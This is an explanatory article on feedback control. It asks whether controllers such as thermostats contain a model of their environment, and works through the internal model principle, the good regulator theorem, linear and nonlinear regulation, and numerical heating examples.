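# Whether a feedback controller contains a model of its environment

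## Feedback control and the question about models

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how one system can steer another. Most of it concerns feedback, in which a controller measures the quantity it is meant to control and uses the measurement to adjust its next action. Room thermostats, cruise controls, autopilots and the reflexes that keep a cow's blood temperature steady all work this way. The internal model principle, a result from the mid-1970s, describes what a controller must contain to remove the effect of a disturbance completely. One of its two originators, the engineer W. Murray Wonham, later put it informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), writing that "a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals" it has to track.

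Others think this is plainly false of everyday controllers. In the online essay *Without models*, Kennaway argues that neither a room thermostat nor a cruise control contains a model. The thermostat turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and Kennaway says this rule "is not a model of anything". The engineer who designed the thermostat had a model of the room but did not build it into the device.

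Settling the disagreement requires first agreeing on what the model would represent and what counts as a controller containing one. The answer also depends on how well the controller has to perform, since a device that keeps a room roughly comfortable may need less internal structure than one that holds the temperature exactly.

### The feedback loop

A heated room has all the parts of a feedback loop. The plant is the system being controlled, here the room and its furnace. The controller receives a measurement and sets the action; in a wall thermostat, it shares a case with the temperature sensor. The user chooses a set point, say 20°C, and the difference between the set point and the measured temperature is the error. A disturbance is an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the set point, such as heat leaking through the walls, wind, or an open door. The loop is closed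 because the furnace changes the temperature, which changes the error, which changes what the furnace does.

Many controllers receive only the error, an arrangement known as error feedback. Such a controller has no separate information about a cold night or an open window, which affect it only by changing the room's temperature.

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* shows the benefit of feedback using a simplified car. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade reduces the speed by 5 mph. A controller with no speedometer can set the throttle to a tenth of the desired speed. On a level road the car then reaches exactly the desired speed, but at a setting of 65 mph a 1% hill slows it to 60. If the controller instead sets the throttle to ten times the error, the difference between the desired and actual speeds, the same hill slows the car by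 only about a twentieth of 1 mph. However, the car then runs at about 64.4 mph even on a level road.

The controller without feedback is the one that depends on a fact about the car. Its rule assumes a figure of ten for the engine and works only while that figure is correct. If the engine loses a tenth of its power, the speed on the flat also falls by a tenth. With feedback, the same loss barely changes the speed.

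Control theorists add one more element, which need not correspond to any piece of hardware. They assume that disturbances and set points come from an exosystem, an autonomous process (one that evolves by its own state alone) that drives the plant and the controller but is not affected by them. Wonham compares it to an orchestra playing to an "attentive but passive audience". A room in steady cold has the simplest kind of exosystem, one whose state w never changes, so dw/dt = 0. This law doesn't fix the value of w, so the outdoor temperature could be 5°C or −10°C. For a room exposed to day and night, the exosystem would oscillate with a period of 24 hours, again with the size and timing of the swing left open. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) sets up the general problem in this way. The designer assumes the law but not the starting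 state, and wants one controller that works for every signal the law can produce.

Real weather does not follow such a simple law. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Wonham once called the exosystem a "convenient fiction", a placeholder for whatever disturbances the controller has to compensate for. So to claim that a controller models its exosystem is to claim that it models a process the theorist has partly chosen.

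### Three ways to run a heater

An ordinary on-off thermostat switches the furnace on below one temperature and off above a slightly higher one. In the textbook's example, the air outside stays at 50°F (10°C) while the set point jumps from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace runs until the house is a little too warm, then stays off until it is a little too cool, and the cycle repeats, so the error never settles at zero. This is good enough for most purposes. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of a good thermostat one that keeps the temperature between 19°C and 25°C, which on-off switching can do.

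Proportional control makes the heat output a constant times the error, so a room two degrees too cold gets twice the heat of a room one degree too cold. The drawback is that a room losing heat to the outside settles below its target temperature. Suppose the target is 20°C, the air outside is at 0°C, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than that air. Holding the room at 20°C takes 2,000 watts, but a proportional controller supplies no heat when the error is zero. The room therefore settles at the temperature where the remaining error produces exactly as much heat as the room loses. That temperature is 16°C with a constant of 400 watts per degree of error and 19°C with a constant of 1,900, and no finite constant gets the room to 20°C.

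Raising the constant reduces the steady error but can make the loop unstable. In a worked example with a different plant in *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) find that constants of 1, 2 and 5 leave steady errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change. The response oscillates more as the constant increases, and at 8 the loop becomes unstable.

Operators of early controllers closed the gap by hand. They added a fixed amount of output, the reset value, and adjusted it to bring the error to zero. Integral control does the adjusting automatically by adding a term for the error accumulated over time:

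u(t) = k_p e(t) + k_i ∫ e(τ) dτ

Here u is the heat output, e is the error, the integral runs from the start to the present time t, and k_p and k_i are constants the designer picks. The component whose state is the accumulated error is called an integrator. Its value rises while the room is too cold, falls while the room is too warm, and stays constant when the error is zero. The room above settles only at 20°C, where the integral term supplies all 2,000 watts. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5°C and stays there, the error reappears, the integral term rises to 2,500 watts, and the error returns to zero.

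Åström and Murray give a general argument for this. If the output and the error both settle to constant values, the error must be zero, because a nonzero error would keep the integral growing and the output would not settle. The argument does not require the plant to be linear or the designer to know the plant's parameters precisely. It does require the system to settle, which badly chosen constants can prevent.

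Control theorists call regulation exact when the error tends to zero over time rather than just staying small. They call it robust if the error still tends to zero after small changes in the system's parameters, such as a slightly draughtier room or a slightly weaker furnace.

Controllers of this kind are common. Åström and Murray quote a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand regulatory controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, 97% of which used PID control, which combines proportional and integral terms with a third term for the error's rate of change. Writers on both sides of the argument accept the same equation for these controllers but disagree about whether the controllers contain a model. Wonham offers the integrator in a PID controller as the familiar example of an internal model. Kennaway, in a reply about PID control, grants that the engineer has a model but denies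 that the controller does: "There isn't one there." Åström and Murray observe that a controller with only proportional and integral terms does not use predictions of the system's future state, and they contrast it with more advanced controllers that compute such predictions from a mathematical model.

### What the model would be a model of

In the heated room, the model of the exosystem that Wonham has in mind might be a component that swings up and down once every 24 hours, as the outdoor temperature does. It doesn't need to include anything about the insulation or the furnace. It also carries no information about the effects of the controller's actions, because by definition those actions don't affect the exosystem.

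A model of the plant would cover different facts, such as how fast the room warms at a given furnace output and how fast it cools with the furnace off. The "divide by ten" rule in the cruise control without a speedometer is a one-number model of this kind. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) argues that regulators must be models of the system they regulate.

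A model might also cover the consequences of the controller's own actions, such as what the temperature would be at seven o'clock if the furnace started now, or if it started an hour later. Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Bin and colleagues report many reasons to think that brains have something similar, which predicts the sensory result of a motor command and produces an error signal when the actual input differs. In artificial intelligence, a world model is information in an agent that predicts how its environment changes, usually in response to the agent's actions. All of these overlap with a model of the plant, because the plant is what the actions affect. But a regulator can depend on a fact about its plant, as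 the "divide by ten" rule does, without comparing possible actions.

Writers switch between these objects rather freely, which is easy because "environment" can mean more than one of them. Baltieri and colleagues use it for the exosystem and keep the plant separate. In the paper led by Virgo, the same four authors use it for everything outside the agent, so a thermostat's environment includes the room. Conant and Ashby's abstract begins with a regulator that must match the structure of the system it regulates and ends with a brain that must form models of its environment. In control engineering, *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (2023) repeats a common summary of the internal model principle, "every good regulator must incorporate a model of the outside world". This is nearly Conant and Ashby's title, but here the "outside world" is the source of the signals the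 regulator has to process, not the system it regulates.

### What "contain" could mean

The most literal reading is that some part of the controller has dynamics that match those of the thing modelled. Craik defined a model as a physical or chemical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of several frequencies so that its output closely follows the tide. Baltieri and colleagues give an exact definition in the same spirit. For two systems X and M that run without input, M models X if there is a map f from the states of X onto the states of M such that

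f(next state of x) = next state of f(x)

for every state x. Letting X run for one step and then translating gives the same answer as translating first and letting M run for one step. The map may discard detail, so many states of X can correspond to one state of M. An engineer who wanted to know whether a controller contained a model in this sense could, in principle, open the case and look for the matching part.

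Virgo and colleagues use a looser relation, in which a model is a description that an observer can apply. The observer assigns each internal state of the controller a "belief" about the hidden state of its environment. The assignment must be consistent, meaning that when a sensor reading moves the controller into a new state, the belief assigned to that state must follow from the old belief and the reading. A different observer might assign different beliefs to the same device, but Virgo and colleagues do not regard the choice as arbitrary, because the regularities in the device's behaviour that allow a consistent assignment are real. They also accept that the resulting model may be trivial.

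Commenters on Kennaway's essay discussed how much that concession grants. One objected that even a rock is a model of the universe under the right interpretation. Another, Silas Barta, proposed that a controller has a model of its environment whenever the two share information, meaning that someone who has the controller needs a shorter message to describe the environment. A thermostat passes that test through its sensor reading alone. Kennaway was willing to call the curvature of a thermostat's bimetallic strip a trivial, one-variable model of the temperature, but replied that a thermometer has the same model and controls nothing. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), a philosophy article, raises a related objection to the formal results themselves, that their definitions of a model are too permissive.

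Another approach is to study only the device's behaviour, without looking inside it. Suppose a thermostat accepts requests such as "22°C by seven o'clock" and starts the furnace just in time to meet them. From the starting times for many such requests, an observer could work out how quickly the room warms. The thermostat must hold this information in some form, or it could not keep meeting the deadlines, but the starting times do not show whether the information is in one identifiable component or spread through the whole mechanism. The same experiment on an on-off thermostat would reveal little more than its two switching temperatures. Virgo and colleagues mention work of this kind in machine learning, by Richens and colleagues, who in 2025 studied how to extract world models from agents trained on multiple tasks. Theorems that capable agents must contain world models use "contain" in roughly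 this sense.

### From Craik to Francis and Wonham

Craik offered his 1943 proposal as a hypothesis about thought, with calculating machines and anti-aircraft predictors as his analogies. By then engineers had reached a related idea through practical work. According to Wonham's short history, the theory developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories by the 1930s implied that error feedback alone needs high amplification to shrink the error, whereas adding a model of the process that generates the reference signal brings the error to zero with moderate amplification. In 1958 Otto Smith built an internal model into a scheme for predictive control. Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem was meant to change the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", but they concentrated on regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance directly. They dismissed control by error, the type used in on-off, proportional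 and integral control of a heater, as "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because, by their measure, it can never remove all the variation in the outcome, so "its success can only be partial". Francis and Wonham (1975) studied what control by error needs in order to regulate its output robustly, and named the principle in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. A second paper, by Wonham and Francis (1976), appeared in *Automatica*, and in the same year Wonham (1976) extended the idea from linear systems to abstract automata in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*. Bin and colleagues, following the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, now regard the principle more as a template for many theorems, each with its own assumptions, than as a single theorem.

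## The internal model principle for linear systems

The simplest version of the internal model principle concerns a single loop with one measured quantity and one action. Its proof takes a few lines of algebra with transfer functions, which let engineers work with a linear system without solving its differential equations.

### Transfer functions, poles and zeros

A system is linear if its responses add up. Twice the input gives twice the output, and two inputs together give the sum of the outputs that each would give alone. The Laplace transform turns the differential equations of such a system into ordinary algebra by replacing each time derivative with multiplication by a symbol, s. Take a plant whose output y follows

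dy/dt = −2y + u

where u is the controller's action. If the plant starts at rest, the transformed equation is sy = −2y + u, which gives y = u/(s + 2). The fraction 1/(s + 2) is the plant's transfer function. Multiplying it by the transform of any input gives the transform of the output.

A pole is a value of s that makes the denominator zero. A pole at λ means that the system, left alone, can produce the signal e^(λt). The plant above has one pole, at −2, so its output dies away like e^(−2t). A pole with a positive real part produces a signal that grows. On the border between decay and growth, a pole at 0 produces a constant, and a pair of poles at iω and −iω produces a steady oscillation of frequency ω, in radians per second. A zero is a value of s that makes the numerator zero, and it corresponds to an input that the system does not pass on. For example, a stable plant with a zero at 0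 responds to a constant input at first, but its output then returns to its original value.

Signals also have transforms. A constant of size d0 becomes d0/s, and a sinusoid of frequency ω becomes (as + b)/(s² + ω²), where a and b depend on its amplitude and phase. The exosystem's law fixes the denominator, which identifies the kind of signal, and its starting state fixes the numerator, which identifies the particular signal of that kind.

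### The condition for removing a disturbance

Write the plant as P = N_P/D_P and the controller as C = N_C/D_C, where each letter on the right stands for a polynomial in s and neither fraction has a common factor left to cancel. Let the set point be zero, so that the error is −y, and let the disturbance d enter at the plant's input, where it adds to the controller's action. Then

y = P(d − Cy)

and solving for y gives

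y = N_P·D_C / (D_P·D_C + N_P·N_C) · d

The loop is stable if every root of D_P·D_C + N_P·N_C has a negative real part. Now suppose the disturbance has the transform N_d/D_d, in lowest terms, and persists, so that no root of D_d has a negative real part. The output becomes

y = N_P·D_C·N_d / [(D_P·D_C + N_P·N_C)·D_d]

In a stable loop, the part of the output that comes from the first factor of the denominator decays to zero. The part that comes from D_d does not, unless D_d cancels with factors in the numerator. N_d shares no factor with D_d, so any cancellation must come from N_P or D_C. If N_P cancels no part of D_d, the output tends to zero only if D_C contains all the poles of the disturbance. The controller must then be able to generate the same class of signals as the exosystem on its own, which is what control theorists mean by an internal model.

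A constant disturbance, for which dw/dt = 0, has a single pole at 0, so D_C must contain the factor s, which means the controller must contain an integrator. With the plant 1/(s + 2), a proportional controller of strength k leaves a permanent offset of d0/(2 + k). If the controller is instead the integrator C = 1/s, the s in its denominator cancels the s in the disturbance's, and the output is d0/(s + 1)². In the time domain this is d0·t·e^(−t), which rises to about 0.37·d0 after one second and then decays to zero. The controller's action settles at −d0, which cancels the disturbance.

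The same integrator does badly against a sinusoid. At one radian per second it leaves the output swinging with half the amplitude of the disturbance, and with no controller at all the figure would be 0.45, so the integrator makes matters slightly worse. The disturbance now has its poles at i and −i, and D_C must contain s² + 1, the denominator of an oscillator of that frequency. The controller C = s/(s² + 1) is one that works. The output becomes

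y = (as + b)/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 2)

which dies away whatever a and b are. The physical reason is resonance. An oscillator that receives a push at its own frequency swings wider and wider, as a child on a swing does. In a stable loop no signal can grow for ever, so the error cannot go on containing that frequency. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021), in *Nonlinear robust periodic output regulation of minimum phase systems*, describe this effect as the oscillators blocking the matching harmonics of the regulated variable.

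If the plant in the example changes from 1/(s + 2) to 1/(s + 3), a 50% increase in its decay rate, the loop remains stable and the output still tends to zero. But any change in the disturbance's frequency prevents exact regulation. If the frequency is 1.1 radians per second instead of 1, the output keeps oscillating at 22% of the disturbance's amplitude, half of what it would be without control.

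The argument has an exception when the plant has a zero, a root of its numerator N_P, at the disturbance's pole. The disturbance then has no lasting effect on the output, whatever the controller contains. But a slight change in the plant can move the zero and let the disturbance through. Adding an internal model doesn't solve this, because if N_P and D_C share a root, D_P·D_C + N_P·N_C has the same root and the loop is not stable. The general theory therefore assumes that the plant has no such zeros. Cichella and Marconi (2026), in *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation*, study disturbances and references that are polynomials in time. All the poles of these signals are at 0, so the paper requires a plant with no zero at 0.

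### When the plant supplies the model

Following a changing set point leads to a slightly different condition. With a reference signal r and no disturbance, the error is

e = D_P·D_C / (D_P·D_C + N_P·N_C) · r

The numerator of the transfer function from reference to error is now the product D_P·D_C of the plant's and controller's denominators. *The Internal Model Principle* (Żak, 2018), a handout for engineering students, states the theorem that the error tends to zero if and only if the loop is stable and the denominator of the reference divides D_P·D_C. The controller therefore need not have the required poles if the plant already has them.

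A water tank with a float valve is an example. The level is the accumulated inflow, so the tank is an integrator, P = 1/s. Suppose the valve lets in water in proportion to the shortfall from the set point, which makes it a proportional controller with no memory. If the tank has no outlet, the level converges to the set point, so the loop tracks a constant reference. But if someone draws water off at a constant rate, the level settles below the set point, where the shortfall lets in as much water as leaves. This drain is a constant disturbance at the plant's input, which D_P does not help the loop reject.

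Whether the controller has a model may therefore depend on where one draws its boundary. For example, a radiator valve may have a motor that turns at a speed proportional to the signal it receives, so that the valve's opening is the integral of that signal. The controller contains an integrator if the valve is counted as part of it, but is an amplifier without memory if the valve is counted as part of the plant. The predicted room temperatures are the same either way. To cancel a disturbance, the model has to lie between the point where the error arises and the point where the disturbance enters, but the algebra doesn't determine whether that part of the loop belongs to the controller or the plant. Żak opens with Bengtsson's 1977 formulation, which places the model "in the closed loop system", and this is the more accurate wording for reference tracking.

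Requiring robustness removes most of this freedom. If the tank develops a leak that grows with the level, its transfer function becomes 1/(s + a), the pole moves away from 0, and the level settles below the set point by a fraction a/(a + k) of the set point. A controller that relied on the tank to integrate no longer regulates exactly, whereas one with its own integrator still does. A leak in the controller's own integrator would cause the same problem, but as Bin and colleagues point out, Francis and Wonham's theory allows arbitrary small changes in the plant and none in the controller. This assumption is part of the reason the principle places the model in the controller.

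Having the right poles is also not enough. Żak considers the plant 1/(s + 2) with a ramp to follow, a reference that rises by one unit per second and has the transform 1/s². A single integrator leaves a constant error of 2. Two integrators in series satisfy the divisibility condition, but they make the loop unstable and the error grows. The controller C = (s + 1)/s², which responds to both the single and the double integral of the error, makes the loop stable, and the error tends to zero. Real designs thus consist of an internal model and a stabiliser, which keeps the loop stable.

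### Several outputs and the reduplicated model

Francis and Wonham proved their theorem for linear plants with any number of inputs and outputs. They showed that robust regulation, which they call structurally stable, requires feedback of the regulated variable and, inside the feedback loop, a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamic structure of the references and disturbances. Conversely, Isidori and Marconi (2008) state in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods* that in a stable loop with both features, regulation remains exact when the plant's parameters change.

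If robustness were not required, a controller would need neither feature. It could measure the outdoor temperature and supply the heat it calculates the room is about to lose. If that calculation were right, the room temperature would stay constant. The controller would need no integrator, because it would measure the disturbance directly. But like the cruise control without a speedometer, it would be only as accurate as its calculation. Isidori and Marconi make the same point about tracking by dynamic inversion, in which a designer computes in advance the input that will produce a desired trajectory. This method requires "perfect knowledge" of both the trajectory and the plant.

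The controller needs a "reduplicated" model, meaning one copy for each regulated output. Suppose two neighbouring rooms each have their own heater, cold weather is the only disturbance, and the first room always needs twice as much extra heat as the second. One integrator could then run both heaters, with its output split two to one. But if someone fits a better window in one room, the ratio changes. The single integrator receives a combination of the two errors and settles when that combination is zero, which can happen with one room too warm and the other too cold. With two integrators, one for each room's error, the system can settle only when both errors are zero.

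The number of disturbances, by contrast, does not affect the number of copies. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) gives a recipe for the linear case in which the model has to match the exosystem's minimal polynomial, the lowest-degree polynomial that covers every kind of signal the exosystem can produce. Ten separate constant disturbances acting on the two rooms make an exosystem with ten state variables, but they are all of one kind, so one integrator per room deals with them. An internal model can therefore be smaller than the exosystem, or larger if there are many outputs.

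The internal model grows quickly as the signals become more complex. For polynomials in time of degree N and p regulated outputs, Cichella and Marconi use (N + 1)·p integrators, so three outputs that must follow cubic curves need twelve. They prove that this drives the error to zero. In a stable loop, the state of the internal model settles into a polynomial of degree at most N, so its (N + 1)th derivative is zero. By the model's equations, this derivative is also an invertible combination of the error and its first N derivatives, so all of these must be zero too. For constants (N = 0), this is Åström and Murray's argument about the integrator.

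Cichella and Marconi also show that the error decays at a rate that depends only on the closed loop, not on the size or shape of the particular polynomial. The principle guarantees the error's final value but little about the transient behavior. The control input can peak and oscillate before the error settles, and this generally gets worse as N increases.

How much of the reduplication is necessary depends on how much robustness is required. In *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, Laakkonen (2017) defines a robust controller as one that regulates every plant it stabilises, not just plants close to the one it was designed for. Every element of the controller's transfer function matrix must then contain the persistent dynamics of the reference signals. The proof uses only reference signals, so the condition is necessary even without disturbances, but it may be stronger than necessary when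 there are disturbances and no references. Paunonen and Pohjolainen instead start from a given set of possible changes to the plant. They find that robustness depends only on how those changes affect the plant's transfer function at the exosystem's frequencies, and that a smaller internal model can be enough when the set of changes is limited.

### What the controller need not contain

The condition on D_C does not depend on the plant. An integrator that holds one room at its set point would also hold a larger room, or a vat of chemicals, at its set point if the loop remained stable. The designer needs to know something about the plant to choose a stabiliser. For example, if increasing the control action lowered the temperature instead of raising it, the integrator would drive the room away from its set point. But this knowledge can be rough, and the controller contains it only as the values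 of a few constants, not as a component that behaves like the plant.

Some controllers built on the principle also include a copy of the plant to improve smoothness and stability margins, although the integrators are enough for exact regulation. Cichella and Marconi wanted to smooth the controller's commands with a filter, to protect the actuator from peaks and oscillations. A filter placed directly in the loop can make the loop unstable, so their controller runs a copy of the plant alongside the real one and uses it to subtract the filter's effect from the measurements. In simulations with a simple one-variable plant, their controller still regulated exactly after the actuator had lost 55% of its effectiveness, while the unfiltered controller failed.

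The designer also does not need to know the disturbance's amplitude or phase in advance, because they appear only in N_d, which is not part of the condition. In the examples above, the controller still ends up containing this information. Once the error has vanished, the plant's total input is zero, so the controller's action must equal −d at every moment, and the amplitude and phase can be read from a recording of it. The designer builds in the frequency, and the error drives the oscillator's state until it fits the disturbance's amplitude and phase.

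The model also does not have to be a separate component. Cichella and Marconi note that any set of equations related to their chain of integrators by an invertible change of coordinates can replace it, because the proof works for all of them. The integrators might then be mixed together, with no single part of the controller whose value is the accumulated error. In the linear theory, a controller "contains" a model if some change of coordinates would separate out a subsystem with the right dynamics.

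### Nonlinear plants

Holding the error at zero sometimes takes an action other than −d. To make a plant follow a reference, the controller has to supply the input that causes the plant to produce that reference, and this input depends on the plant. In a linear plant this dependence makes little difference, because linear systems change the size and timing of a sinusoid but not its frequency. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi give this as the intuitive reason why the linear theorem is so robust. However much the parameters change, as long as the plant remains linear and the loop stable, the signals in the loop settle to the exosystem's frequencies, which the internal model can already generate.

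Nonlinear plants do create new frequencies. Suppose a plant follows dy/dt = −y³ + u, and the controller has to make y equal to sin t. Substituting gives the required input:

u = cos t + sin³ t = cos t + ¾ sin t − ¼ sin 3t

The exosystem contains only the frequency 1, but the control input also contains the frequency 3. An oscillator tuned to the exosystem cannot supply frequency 3, so the error cannot stay at zero. *Nonadaptive Output Regulation of Second-Order Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2025) concludes more generally that the internal model from linear systems theory does not work for nonlinear regulation.

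Isidori and Byrnes (1990), in *Output regulation of nonlinear systems*, found the general form of this calculation. Let the exosystem follow dw/dt = s(w), let the plant follow dx/dt = f(w, x, u), and let the error be h(w, x). One looks for two functions of the exosystem's state, x(w) for the plant and u(w) for the control input, such that

(∂x/∂w)·s(w) = f(w, x(w), u(w)) and h(w, x(w)) = 0

The first equation requires the plant, given the input u(w), to stay on x(w) as the exosystem moves, and the second requires the error to stay zero. Isidori and Byrnes proved that, under standard assumptions, exact regulation of a known plant is possible if and only if a partial differential equation of this sort has a solution. In the example above, u(w) is the expression containing the third harmonic.

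Under error feedback, a controller that regulates exactly receives zero input, so it has to generate u(w) from its own state. Isidori and Marconi prove for a broad class of nonlinear plants that, for each steady motion of the exosystem and plant, the controller has a starting state from which it produces exactly the required control with zero error as its input. They present this result as the nonlinear version of the internal model principle. Engineers still call this an internal model, but it now has to generate the steady-state control input, which depends on the plant as well as the exosystem. In the example, the third harmonic comes from the y³ term in the plant. The controller still doesn't need to represent what the plant would do under other inputs.

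Bin and colleagues credit Huang and Lin with turning this observation into a design method. As *Data-driven design of steady-state feedforward inputs for nonlinear systems under partial measurement* (2026) also explains, the control input contains only finitely many harmonics if the exosystem oscillates and u(w) is a polynomial in its state. A controller can therefore include an oscillator for each harmonic. For each component of the error, the controller in *Data-driven harmonic output regulation of a class of nonlinear systems* (2024) has an integrator and a chosen number of oscillators at multiples of a basic frequency. Such a design tolerates some uncertainty about the plant. If the plant above had −2y³ instead of −y³, the third harmonic would double in size, and the same two oscillators would adjust to it. If the plant also had a y⁵ term, a fifth harmonic would appear and the controller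 would need a third oscillator.

For cases where u(w) is not a polynomial, Isidori and Marconi describe a more general controller, made of a linear filter of sufficient size followed by a nonlinear function that converts the filter's state into the control input. They prove that a suitable function exists, but the proof gives no method for finding it, which remains a practical obstacle. Wang and Guay (2026) note in *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation* that such designs still depend on an explicit form of the function, although recent work has constructed the function without requiring that form for a restricted class of plants.

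Robustness is much harder to obtain for nonlinear systems than for linear ones, and Bin, Astolfi and Marconi proved that it is impossible in general. Their counterexample is the simple plant dx/dt = sin t + u, where the error is x itself. An oscillator of frequency 1 regulates it exactly. They then add to the disturbance a small continuous function q(w), possibly nonlinear, of the exosystem's state w. However small q is required to be, it can be chosen to add any mixture of the first N harmonics with small enough amplitudes. Specifying such a mixture takes 2N + 1 independent numbers, two for each harmonic and one for a constant. A smooth controller with finitely many state variables has only as many numbers to adjust as it has state variables, so it cannot generate all the mixtures when N is large enough. Therefore, no smooth, finite-dimensional controller regulates this plant both exactly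 and robustly.

The result depends on what counts as a small change. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi limit the values of q but not its slope, so q can be tiny and still vary rapidly. If the plant and its perturbed versions are all polynomials of a fixed order, exact regulation can still be possible, because the number of harmonics is then bounded. The theorem also leaves open whether discontinuous controllers, or ones with infinitely many state variables, could succeed. In practice, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi recommend giving up exactness. Amplifying the error strongly enough can keep it as small as desired, as Isidori and Marconi show for the plants they consider. Alternatively, a controller with a set of oscillators can robustly remove chosen harmonics from the error and leave the others, provided the loop settles into a periodic motion. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2022) study which guarantees of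 this kind remain when the plant varies in a generic way.

Constant disturbances don't cause this difficulty, because a constant that passes through a nonlinearity is still a constant and adds no new harmonics. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi point out that an integrator therefore still regulates exactly in a nonlinear plant, as long as the disturbance and the change in the plant are small and the loop was exponentially stable to begin with.

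## What different thermostats contain

The heated room of the earlier examples loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. Suppose also that warming it by one degree takes 1,000,000 joules. With T for the room temperature, T_out for the outdoor temperature and u for the heat supplied in watts,

1,000,000 · dT/dt = u − 100(T − T_out)

The set point is 20°C and the outdoor temperature is 0°C, so holding the set point takes 2,000 watts of heating. With the heating off, the room's temperature falls about 63% of the way to the outdoor temperature in 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. Because the room loses heat, it can't act as an integrator, as the tank with the float valve could, so any internal model has to be in the thermostat.

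### Proportional control and the integrator

A proportional controller that supplies K watts per degree of error, with no bias term, leaves a steady error of

e = 2,000/(100 + K)

which reproduces the earlier figures of 4 degrees at K = 400 and 1 degree at K = 1,900. The controller has no memory, so at K = 400 it can supply 1,600 watts only while the error is 4 degrees. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5°C, the error grows to 5 degrees.

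Operators once set a fixed reset value by hand. A value of 2,000 watts would remove the error at 0°C outside but leave an error of 1 degree at −5°C.

Suppose the controller with K = 400 has settled at 16°C, and someone switches on an integral term with a gain of 0.1 watts per degree-second. The room reaches 20°C about three and a half hours later, overshoots by less than a tenth of a degree and settles. By then the integrator has accumulated 20,000 degree-seconds of error and supplies all 2,000 watts of heat.

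The linear theorem predicts this for a constant disturbance. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) derives the same controller by treating the set point and the unknown disturbance as a single outside signal. Both are constant, so the model of the pair is just an integrator, which the designer puts in the control law. The integrator therefore handles both a new set point and a change in the weather.

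### What the 2,000 watts stands for

The integrator settles at the heat that the controller must request to keep the room at 20°C. This value follows the same law as a steady outdoor temperature, dw/dt = 0, and if nothing else changes, it rises by 100 watts for each degree that the outdoor temperature falls. But it is not a record of the weather, because many combinations of room and weather need the same heat. The integrator would also settle at 2,000 watts if it were 10°C outside and an open window had doubled the heat loss to 200 watts per degree, or if it were −5°C outside and there were five people in the room, each giving off 100 watts. If the heater delivers only 80% of the heat requested, the integrator settles at 2,500 watts in the original room and weather.

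The value 2,000 in the thermostat represents the total correction the room currently needs. Working out the outdoor temperature from it also requires facts the thermostat doesn't contain, such as the heat loss per degree and the number of people in the room. In the linear theorem, the disturbance is likewise an amount added at the plant's input, where a colder night and a few guests leaving have the same effect.

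Some designs do recover the disturbance. *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* (2026) describes an observer whose estimate converges to the true disturbance for a class of nonlinear plants with disturbances that are combinations of sinusoids. However, the designer constructs the internal model from the plant's equations as well as knowledge of the exosystem. A thermostat that inferred the outdoor temperature from its own heat output would similarly need a figure for the room's heat loss.

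### Measuring the weather instead

Another thermostat might have a sensor outdoors and none in the room. It calculates the heat that the room should need, using an assumed loss of 90 watts per degree:

u = 90(20 − T_out)

At 0°C outside, the thermostat supplies 1,800 watts and the room ends at 18°C. At −5°C, it supplies 2,250 watts and the room ends at 17.5°C. The error is always a tenth of the difference between the set point and the outdoor temperature, because the assumed heat loss is a tenth too low.

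This thermostat more plausibly contains a model of the plant than the integrator does. The number 90 describes the room, though inaccurately, and the controller uses it to predict how much heat the room will lose at 20°C. The correct figure of 100 would make the regulation exact in steady weather, but not robust, because the outdoor sensor does not detect changes in the room. If a badly fitting window raised the loss to 120 watts per degree, the room would cool to 16.7°C. If a 500-watt electric fire were turned on instead, the room would warm to 25°C.

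The thermostat with the integrator returns the room to 20°C in both cases, supplying 2,400 watts with the bad window and 1,500 with the fire. It has no model of the plant, yet it reaches the set point that the thermostat with a model misses.

The two methods also work well together. If the controller uses the outdoor sensor to set 90 watts per degree and an integrator adds a correction based on the indoor temperature, the integrator only has to provide the missing 200 watts. The model of the plant reduces the error while the room is settling, and the integrator removes the rest.

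### Day and night

Let the outdoor temperature now swing between −5°C and 5°C every 24 hours. The heat needed to hold the room at 20°C swings by 500 watts on either side of 2,000. For a controller with transfer function C that receives only the error, the daily swing in the error has the amplitude

500 / |100 + 1,000,000·iω + C(iω)|

where ω is 2π divided by 86,400 seconds, or about 0.0000727 radians per second. The table gives the error after each loop has settled into its daily pattern. The feedback controllers all have K = 400.

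| Heating control | Average error (degrees) | Daily swing either side (degrees) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 2,000 watts | 0 | 4.04 |
| Outdoor sensor, assumed loss of 90 watts per degree | 2 | 0.40 |
| Proportional | 4 | 0.99 |
| Proportional and integral | 0 | 0.36 |
| Proportional, integral and 24-hour oscillator | 0 | 0 |

The integrator removes the average error, but the daily swing is still about a third as large as under proportional control. Raising the integral gain reduces the swing further, though no finite gain eliminates it. At ten times the gain, the swing falls to 0.04 degrees, but after any sudden change the temperature oscillates with a period of nearly two hours before settling.

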